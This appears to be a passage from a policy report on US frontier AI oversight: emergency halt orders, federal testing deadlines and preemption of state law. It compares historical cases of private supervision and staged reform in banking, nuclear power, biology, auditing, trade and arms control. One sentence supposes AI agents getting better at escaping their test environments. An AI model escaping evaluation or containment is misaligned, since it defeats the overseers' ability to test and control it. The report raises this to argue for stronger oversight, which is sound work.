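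The secretary could then suspend a model's development, internal use or release. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and a company that violated one could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

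These rules address much of what the government and Anthropic argued about in June, when export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order, so an administration could not use export controls for that purpose.

Under the bill, the secretary could order a stop as soon as the law took effect, but the verifiers whose routine checks should inform that decision might not start work for well over a year. Until then, the secretary would have to rely on voluntary tests, incident reports and whatever companies disclosed. The power would also be of little use against a danger that grew gradually, because the secretary could use it only when the risk was imminent.

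### When a testing deadline passes

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment. Khan points out that this would make the government's check weakest when CAISI was busiest.

Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each evaluation and a single team that needs 20 days per model. Three developers submit models on the same day. The team finishes the first on day 20, the second on day 40 and the third on day 60. The second and third developers can release their models on day 30, when the team is halfway through one evaluation and has not begun the other. A developer that expected a bad result could time its submission for a busy period.

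A deadline protects companies from an agency that blocks every release by doing nothing. Khan suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. In the example, a 30-day extension would let the team finish all three evaluations, but would delay one model by 10 days and another by 30.

Money alone may not solve the staffing problem. The June draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the main constraint to be the salaries of experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Even if CAISI finished on time, the developer could read a warning, publish it and release the model anyway. The company might face liability later, but that would not undo a catastrophe.

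### Whether federal law should override state law

The technology industry wants one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses and may drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

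The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. The state frontier laws share most of their requirements and put their main duties on a few very large companies, which can afford to comply with several such laws. Many of the 131 laws concern subjects other than frontier safety.

The strongest argument against an early override is that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, there may be a period with neither. OpenAI proposes overriding state laws once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, but Khan warns that enacting an override takes much less time than building the tests and institutions meant to replace those laws.

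The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, shows how such a gap could open. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, its override would have applied that day, just as New York's law was due to begin. Developers would have had to report on new models immediately. But the government would have had until 30 June to set minimum standards for safety frameworks and open a channel for incident reports, and companies would have had until January 2028 to publish the frameworks and arrange audits. The largest developers would have had a year to hire a verifier after the first available one was licensed, so a licence granted in October 2027 would have given them until October 2028.

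It is also unclear whether the override covers existing state laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that the duties in an existing law are not new. But Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected the California, New York and Illinois laws to be "federalized". Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one starts.

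State legislators also worry about losing the ability to respond to new dangers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze and warned that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill on frontier AI failed after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December. Fiefia would still let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which narrows his disagreement with the industry.

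On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the override to a "floor". States could keep laws that are more protective than the federal law, which would override weaker ones. This would prevent Congress from lowering standards, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only when someone had been injured, while the federal bill allows 72 hours and covers loss of control without injury. If courts compared whole laws, the state could lose its faster deadline. If they compared individual clauses, companies might have to follow parts of both laws. Companies would also still face some of the variation that the industry wants to remove.

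*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December and that Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. Such a standard would be hard to reconcile with a floor that lets stricter state laws stand.

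The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, Trump signed an executive order that December creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws. Lawsuits may still influence states before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. EPIC says the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

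## Industries where private supervision came before law

While Congress and the states argue over whose rules should apply, AI companies could agree to private supervision. Banks, nuclear utilities, biologists and accountants in the United States all did so without a law requiring it. Some of these arrangements lasted decades, but one lasted only about two years.

### The New York clearing house

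In 1853 New York's banks founded a clearing house, where they settled the cheques that their customers had written to one another. This was faster than each bank sending messengers to all the others, as they had done before, but a bank could still end the day owing more than it could pay. As Gorton explains in *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking* (2013), the clearing house began to supervise its members to limit this risk. It set minimum capital and reserves, restricted interest rates, audited the banks and charged them fees to cover the cost.

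A bank that broke the rules could lose access to the clearing house. In its first six years, the clearing house suspended two members, expelled six and readmitted four, according to minutes cited in Gorton's earlier paper, *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985). When rumours spread about a member, it sent in auditors and announced what they found.

Members also shared one another's losses. In a panic, a bank that was short of cash could pledge assets to the clearing house and receive loan certificates, which the other members had to accept as payment. If the bank then failed owing more than its pledged assets were worth, the other members covered the difference in proportion to their capital. Every member therefore had a reason to identify weak banks before the next panic.

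The New York clearing house had around 60 members, and only five failed in the five major panics between 1873 and 1907. Its members were the country's largest banks, so they may have been safer to begin with. During a panic, the clearing house also protected them by hiding their weaknesses. It stopped publishing figures for individual banks, and Gorton writes that it sometimes certified a bank as solvent despite private doubts. That may have prevented needless bank runs, but it shows that members who share a loss can have a reason to conceal problems as well as to look for them. An industry body for AI could be tempted to do the same if one member's failure threatened to bring strict regulation on all of them.

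The clearing house did little for banks that did not join. Jaremski (2017), in *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed*, studied seven states from 1880 to 1910 and found that only 56.3% of banks in cities with a clearing house were members. About 35% of members closed over those 30 years, compared with almost 55% of non-members in the same cities. Differences between the banks could explain some of this gap, but after controlling for their finances and local growth, Jaremski still found that a new clearing house made non-members more likely to close. They had deposited more of their money in other banks, apparently believing that the clearing house would protect the whole city.

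The New York clearing house's reserve requirements kept out trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did. When depositors rushed to withdraw their money from the trust companies in the panic of 1907, the clearing house refused to help. The financier J.P. Morgan had to organise a rescue with money from the Treasury and private individuals. The panic persuaded Congress to create the Federal Reserve, which opened in 1914 and could lend to banks across the country.

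Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the clearing house as a precedent for supervising AI companies by contract before there is a law. The precedent is imperfect because the clearing house made up for public supervision that was weak but already existed. Federal examiners had inspected nationally chartered banks since the 1860s.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission appointed by President Carter concluded that meeting the government's minimum requirements was not enough, and that the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence". That year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and funded it through dues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, kept its power to license, inspect and fine the utilities.

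INPO checks plants through peer review. Its inspection teams include staff from other nuclear plants, who can spot problems that the plant's own workers overlook and bring good ideas back to their own plants, as Scientific American's *Safety First* explains. The teams compare the plant with standards stricter than the NRC's. By early 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

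INPO delivers its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it also gathers the industry's chief executives once a year in a closed session and shows them all the plants ranked from best to worst. The executive whose plant ranks last has to face peers whose businesses that plant endangers.

A bad rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement power. The insurer receives INPO's reports and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Since 1975, federal law has also required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more harm to the public than ordinary insurance covers.

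*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credits the nuclear industry's self-regulation with transforming safety after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry. In its first 15 years, the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they fixed specific problems, according to *Nuclear the example for safety culture* in the industry publication World Nuclear News.

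The public regulator made this pressure more effective. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and president left in 1988. INPO could not order the plant closed, but the utility had to satisfy the NRC before reopening it.

It is difficult to tell how much of the later improvement in safety came from INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities earned more when their plants ran without interruptions.

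Private supervision also reduced some public checks. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at the time of the review. Over two years, however, the NRC had decided about 12 times not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Because INPO's warnings were not public, GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own public notices regardless.

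INPO argued that secrecy made utilities more candid and that publicity would make them aim only for the legal minimum. NRC inspectors could read its evaluations but not keep copies. An anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader later obtained confidential INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's public ones, which mentioned fewer than half of the problems INPO had found, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The group had an interest in making nuclear power look dangerous, and some of the missing problems may have been minor, but the public could not check whether they were.

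The inspections that the NRC cut back had their own weakness, because they looked mainly at how managers ran a plant. One inspection missed the risk of extensive equipment failures at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shortly before they happened. The NRC then began examining individual safety systems in depth, from design through testing. Auditors under the White House Accord have a similarly narrow task.

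### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1973, about 140 molecular biologists at a private meeting in New Hampshire learned that they would soon be able to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. Time's *Doomsday* describes them as electrified by the news, but some worried about risks such as a harmless bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus escaping from a laboratory and infecting people.

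In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to pause this research until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was probably easier to observe because few laboratories could do the experiments and it would last only until the conference, seven months later. There were also no existing products for it to affect.

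About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards that became stricter as the risk increased. Researchers would do the more dangerous experiments in more secure laboratories and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the government agency that funds most American biomedical research, turned many of these principles into guidelines.

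The guidelines bound institutions that received NIH money for this research. A scientist who ignored them could lose grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California did after he treated two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval. But they did not bind companies that paid for their own research. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976, the year the guidelines appeared. Two senators urged President Ford that July to find ways to get everyone to follow them. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none, and companies complied voluntarily.

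Local government closed part of the gap. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that the NIH released its guidelines on the same day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated banning the research, including at Harvard and MIT. In 1977 the city instead made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in Cambridge. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that the Asilomar principles were meant for academic research and that standards for commercial products came later. In 1986 the federal government divided responsibility for those products among existing agencies.

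*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. The NIH relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the feared dangers failed to appear. This case is a good example of starting with strict rules and loosening them as evidence accumulates, but it cannot show whether the same rules would have contained a real danger or whether scientists would have kept to a longer moratorium. Commercial interest was already growing during the pause, when Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique.

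### Auditing before and after Enron

American public companies have had to publish independently audited accounts since the 1930s, but the accounting profession long wrote the auditing standards and largely policed itself. In the 1970s, after several corporate scandals, members of Congress threatened to regulate auditors directly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants responded in 1977 with a programme of peer review. Another accounting firm would check each member firm's quality controls every three years, and a new Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of people from outside the profession, would oversee the programme.

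The board had outside members and a public mission, but it depended on funding from the accounting firms it was meant to watch, which also paid for the reviews. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to investigate whether auditors were breaking the rules against investing in their own clients. The part of the institute that funded the board said it would not pay for the investigation.

The reviews were weak too. Firms chose which competitors would review them, none of the largest firms ever failed a review, and reviewers did not examine audits already subject to lawsuits. INPO also used peer reviewers, but it chose the teams itself and judged every plant against the same standards.

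Enron, a large energy trading company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen both its audit fees and its other fees. A month after the collapse, Andersen published its latest peer review, in which its rival Deloitte had found that Andersen's quality controls provided reasonable assurance of meeting professional standards.

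The Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002. Andersen, which had destroyed documents about Enron, was convicted of obstructing justice in June and stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little was left of the firm. Opposition to a new law faded after WorldCom, a telecommunications company and another Andersen client, admitted to a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act that July, 25 years after the profession had set up peer review to avoid such a law.

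The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine auditors or ban them from auditing public companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so an auditor can't stop an investigation by refusing to pay. Only two of the five board members may be accountants.

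Congress also compromised between publicity and candour. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in particular audits without naming the client, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, the criticisms stay private. An AI supervisor could use the same rule for weaknesses in a company's monitoring, because publishing them immediately might help attackers.

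Public supervision had its own failures. Between 2015 and 2017, former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG used them to improve its inspection results. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A body that tests AI models with secret questions would have to guard against similar leaks to developers that hire its former staff.

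### What the cases have in common

| Case | What prompted private supervision | Who paid | Strongest private sanction | How long it lasted | What brought in public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | The risks of settling cheques | Member banks | Expulsion from the clearing house | 61 years, until 1914 | The panic of 1907 |
| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island | Utilities | Pressure from other chief executives and higher insurance costs | Since 1979, and still operating | The NRC was already there |
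| Biology | A new technique with unknown risks | Research institutions and public funders | Disapproval from colleagues | About two years, until 1976 | The NIH's control over grants, amid public concern |
| Auditing | A threat of legislation | Accounting firms | Expulsion from the programme | 25 years, until 2002 | Enron and WorldCom |

Private supervision worked best where one member's failure could hurt the others. Banks covered one another's losses, and utilities feared that another accident would close their plants. Biologists worried that a mistake would lead to a ban on all their work. The large accounting firms had less reason to worry, because when one firm lost a client to scandal or bankruptcy, its rivals did not usually suffer. When Andersen collapsed, its competitors took over many of its clients and staff.

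The supervisor also needed a way to penalise members that ignored it, and a public authority made that threat more credible. But auditing shows that a regulator in the background isn't enough. The SEC could discipline auditors before 2002, yet it relied heavily on a private programme that rarely punished anyone.

These four cases can't show how often private supervision succeeds. They are famous because they worked unusually well or failed spectacularly, and many forgotten programmes may have achieved little. The American chemical industry adopted one such programme, Responsible Care, in 1988, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no independent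 checks or meaningful penalties.

The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The national commission that investigated the disaster supported an industry body, but only alongside stronger government oversight. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, the commission argued that the industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without this oversight. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation can "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. INPO does not lobby, so it can criticise its members more easily.

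### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

AI companies share some of the damage when one of them has an accident. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work. A catastrophe could also lead governments to restrict every developer. But a developer can gain from a rival's smaller failures, because customers can switch to its models. By contrast, nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they could criticise one another without competing for the same customers.

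Companies could agree by contract to share losses. Suppose five developers form a joint insurer that charges a company with good safety ratings $50 million a year and one with poor ratings $200 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the difference is less than 1% of revenue, probably too little to make it delay an important model. An agreement to cover one another's damages, as the banks did, would matter more. If an accident caused $10 billion in damage that the responsible company could not pay, each of the other four would owe $2.5 billion. They would want to inspect each other's laboratories before signing such an agreement, and might refuse to sign it.

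No private body can impose a strong sanction on frontier developers. A bank needed the other banks to accept its cheques, but an AI developer can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation. Suppliers of chips and data centres could refuse to serve a company that left the arrangement, but some of them, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI. An independent body would have to decide when to cut off a developer, because a supplier could otherwise use safety as an excuse to weaken a competitor.

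In Europe, AI companies answer to a public regulator, the European Commission, which can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. In the United States, the government has used export controls to force a model offline, but no agency routinely licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. An American AI body modeled on INPO could warn a company that its model was unsafe, but could not count on a regulator to act if the company ignored the warning.

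Private supervision would also miss some developers, just as xAI remains outside the Frontier Model Forum. The history of the clearing houses suggests that partial coverage can itself be dangerous. If the best-known developers passed independent reviews, customers might assume that AI in general had become safer and take fewer precautions with unreviewed models.

Even a body with every developer as a member would need to know what to look for. Bank supervisors could examine balance sheets, and nuclear engineers understood one another's reactors. Peer review would be harder in AI because visiting engineers could learn a rival's trade secrets and there are no settled tests for many of the most serious risks. A supervisor might therefore rely on measures that are easy to count. BP said it had cut injuries and spills by about 75% between 1999 and 2009, but an explosion at its Texas City refinery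 killed 15 people in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling a BP well when it exploded in 2010. The company had concentrated on the safety of individual workers and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent disasters. An AI company could likewise report that its models refuse more dangerous requests each year while its agents become better at escaping their test environments.

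## Staged reform of constitutions, economies and treaties

A provisional arrangement can show what should replace it, but only if people learn from it. The biologists working with recombinant DNA learned from theirs, but the auditors' peer reviews revealed little before Enron collapsed. Economists studied this problem closely in the 1990s, when Europe's formerly communist countries had to decide how quickly to introduce markets.

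### The value of a first step

A government that reforms in stages can stop if the first stage goes badly. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, compared gradual reform with a "big bang", in which the government carries out all the reforms at once. Their argument for gradual reform rests partly on option value, the value of being able to change course later.

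Suppose a full reform would be worth either +10 or −12 to a country, with equal probability. The government can reverse a failed reform, but the damage and expense still leave the country at −6. Immediate reform therefore has an expected value of 2, the average of 10 and −6.

The government could instead take a small first step that reveals whether the full reform would work. If it would, the government continues, having lost 1 to the delay. Otherwise, it abandons the reform and loses 2.

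| Strategy | Result if the reform would succeed | Result if it would fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reform at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Informative first step | 9 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Uninformative first step, then full reform | 9 | −7 | 1 |

The informative step raises the government's payoff by 4 when the reform would fail and lowers it by 1 when the reform would succeed. If the step reveals nothing, the government loses from the delay and then faces the same risk.

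Changing one number at a time shows when staging is better. If the first step reveals the answer with probability *r*, and otherwise reveals nothing, staging is worth 1 + 2.5*r*, which is more than 2 only if *r* is above 0.4. The delay must also do little harm. If it reduced the value of the outcome by more than 4 when the reform went ahead, immediate reform would be better. The full reform must also be hard to undo. If reversing it left the country at −2 instead of −6, immediate reform would be worth 4, and the government would do better to enact the full reform at once and correct any mistakes.

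The example assumes that a first step can work by itself. *Transition*, a set of lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business, explains that reforms often depend on one another, so a country can suffer between the first reform and the second. Freeing prices, for instance, may do little good while state monopolies still set them. Voters could then reject a full reform that would have worked. The White House Accord risks a similar problem by having companies hire auditors before settling the standards those auditors will check.

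Uncertainty about who will benefit can also block a reform that most voters would gain from. Suppose 60% of voters would each gain 2 from a reform and 40% would each lose 4, but nobody knows which group they will be in. Each voter expects to lose 0.4 and votes no, although most would have been glad of the reform afterwards. Dewatripont and Roland argue that gradual reforms may be easier to start, and that governments should order the steps so that early ones create supporters for later ones. A law requiring AI audits, for example, would create auditing firms with a commercial interest in stricter testing.

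Gradual reform can also create opponents. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2016 that most of the formerly communist countries that reformed early were still ahead of those that reformed later, and that elites who favoured gradual reform often wanted to extract as much money as possible during the transition. An AI company that does well under a weak voluntary accord would likewise have a reason to resist anything stronger.

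The evidence from post-communist countries doesn't show whether fast or gradual reform works better, because governments able to reform quickly may also have been better run in other ways. Even Poland, the usual example of "big bang" reform, freed its markets in January 1990 but delayed mass privatisation for years. Iwasaki and Suzuki (2014), in *Radicalism versus Gradualism*, observe that economists were still debating the right strategy 25 years after communism collapsed.

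### South Africa's interim constitution

In 1990, South Africa's white minority government began negotiating with the movements that opposed apartheid. The talks almost collapsed over who would write a new constitution. The government and other minority groups were prepared to give up power but wanted to help design the new system. The liberation movements replied that only elected representatives could write a constitution, and South Africa had not yet held an election open to all adults.

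In November 1993 South Africa's negotiators agreed to replace the constitution in two stages. An interim constitution took effect on 27 April 1994, as the country held its first election with universal suffrage. The new parliament then had two years to write the final constitution and needed a two-thirds majority to adopt it. The final text would have no legal force until a new Constitutional Court certified that every provision complied with 34 Constitutional Principles the negotiators had agreed in advance.

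Parliament, sitting as a Constitutional Assembly, adopted its text on 8 May 1996 with about 86% of the vote. The court heard nine days of argument and considered objections from five political parties and 84 other groups and individuals. In September it refused to certify the text. It praised the document as a whole but found that Parliament could amend it too easily, that it did not adequately protect the independence of watchdogs such as the auditor-general, and that it left the provinces with substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution.

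The Assembly passed an amended text on 11 October (ConstitutionNet, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*). The court held three more days of hearings and approved it on 4 December (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*, 1996). The court's earlier refusal, which could have caused a political crisis, delayed the constitution by about three months.

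The principles reassured groups that knew they would lose a vote. The Inkatha Freedom Party, which wanted strong provinces, had boycotted the Assembly but still argued its case in court. The judges agreed that the first text took too much power from the provinces. The principles were also broad enough to leave most decisions to the elected majority. The court considered only whether the Assembly's choices fell within the agreed limits and refused to consider whether they were wise.

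It is hard to know how much of South Africa's success came from this design. Political violence killed thousands of people during the negotiations, and the transition also depended on leaders who kept returning to the talks. But the design solved the problem that had stalled them.

American legislators face a similar problem with AI, because they know more about what oversight should achieve than about which tests it should use. An interim law could set principles for the permanent system, such as requiring an outside body that can halt dangerous work, evaluators who can publish criticism, and funding that no developer can withhold. A threshold on a particular benchmark would be a poor principle because it could be out of date before anyone applied it.

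One Congress cannot bind the next as South Africa's negotiators bound the Assembly. The South African principles were part of the supreme law, and the court could refuse to give effect to anything that violated them. Congress could imitate this in a limited way by keeping state AI laws in force until an independent body certified that the federal system met the principles. A later Congress could still repeal that condition, but only by passing a new law, so the state laws would remain in force if it did nothing.

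### The provisional trade agreement

After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization (ITO) to work alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The negotiations were slow, so 23 of those governments also made a smaller deal to cut tariffs, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *More GATT Negotiating History* (2017), a post on a trade law blog, describes the GATT as a temporary way to get quick results. Once the ITO's charter took effect, the organisation would take over the tariff cuts.

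Eight governments agreed to apply the GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948. The protocol, reproduced in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, made this easy by requiring governments to follow many of the trade rules only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation", so they did not have to ask their parliaments to change old laws first. It also let them leave with 60 days' notice.

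The United States never ratified the ITO's charter, and the organisation never came into being. The GATT stayed provisional for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995.

Exemptions from GATT rules that were meant to last a year or two lasted for decades. In 1949, a GATT working party found that Brazilian taxes that discriminated against imports broke the rules, but that Brazil could keep them while it applied the agreement provisionally, because an older law required them. In 1989, a dispute panel was still considering whether Norway could use the same exemption to restrict imports of apples and pears. The panel noted that the drafters had expected the International Trade Organization (ITO) to replace the GATT soon, and declined to extend the exemption beyond its original purpose. In 1955, 1965, 1977 and 1990, members considered making the agreement permanent.

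The GATT's own institutions were also weak because its drafters had expected to rely on the ITO's. It had only an interim secretariat and no set procedure for investigating complaints (McRae 2021, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). All the members had to make rulings together, and in practice they decided by consensus, so a country that lost a case could block the ruling against it.

Yet the agreement worked well enough to attract 128 members. McRae counts its tariff reductions among its main successes, and the WTO's *The GATT years* notes that some of the fastest growth ever in world trade happened while the agreement applied. Some of that growth would have come anyway from post-war recovery and cheaper transport. Exporters benefited from the tariff cuts immediately, so the cuts were useful even though the second stage never came.

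The WTO kept the GATT's rules and past decisions, but its *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994) ended provisional application and the general exemption for older laws. It kept one such exemption, for laws like the American Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for US-built ships.

The GATT is a good argument for starting frontier AI governance with a measure that helps even if nothing follows it. A shared channel for reporting AI incidents would do so, since companies could fix a weakness as soon as a rival reported it. An agreement to develop standards later would help only if the standards followed. The GATT also shows that governments will join sooner if they can keep their existing laws, but an AI agreement that exempted existing models or practices would need to set an end date for each exemption.

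### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention. They could not agree on limits for CFCs, so the treaty mainly committed them to research, monitoring and sharing information. They also called for talks on a binding protocol, to finish by 1987 if possible.

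Two months after the signing, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The talks ended on schedule with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

The Montreal Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 parties had ratified it and together they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Countries responsible for more than a third of consumption could therefore block it, but a small consumer could not. Each large producer knew it would not have to make cuts while most of its competitors made none. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so they could not take over the market.

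When governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they did not know how deep the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals should eventually be, so they arranged for experts to review the science at least every four years. If members could not reach consensus on a response, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered. The new limits would bind every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

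They used this procedure almost at once. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica in the 2060s.

Replacing CFCs was cheaper than many companies had feared. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Frontier developers have no similar product to sell if they accept limits on their most capable models. They might still accept a rule that applied only if most of their competitors joined, with market share measured in computing power instead of CFCs.

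The procedure for tightening limits would transfer more easily. Amodei wants an agency to set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Congress could require the agency to review both after every major generation of models and let it tighten them within bounds set by law. Companies would know in advance who could change the rules and on what evidence, and the agency would not need another act of Congress whenever a test became too easy.

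### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for giving them up. An international authority would own or manage the world's most dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to plants that made fuel for bombs. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

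Baruch based his plan on an American report that had concluded that inspection would not be enough. A country could use the same mines and plants for power or for weapons, and inspectors might not notice when it switched to weapons. If an international authority ran the plants, a government that seized one would reveal its intention to make weapons.

The United States would release scientific information in stages, but would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months, then work out most of the controls.

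The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a sequence of steps that would have left the other with most of the risk during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb project and open its territory to outsiders while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to give up its advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

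The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. A different order of steps might not have saved it, because Stalin had already made the bomb a priority and his government also objected to losing its veto and to letting foreigners control Soviet industry.

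Smaller, paired steps would at least have divided the risk more evenly. Suppose two rivals each have ten equally valuable things to give up. If one gives up everything first, it could lose all ten and get nothing back. If they take turns giving up one thing at a time, neither can lose more than one without getting something back, because either can stop if the other cheats.

The same argument over which steps should come first has begun in AI. Amodei wants evaluators in place before companies agree on pace, while Lifland would pause first to persuade China that the United States was serious. If the steps were paired, each country might let inspectors count the chips in one data centre, then give notice of its large training runs, and only then accept a limit on them.

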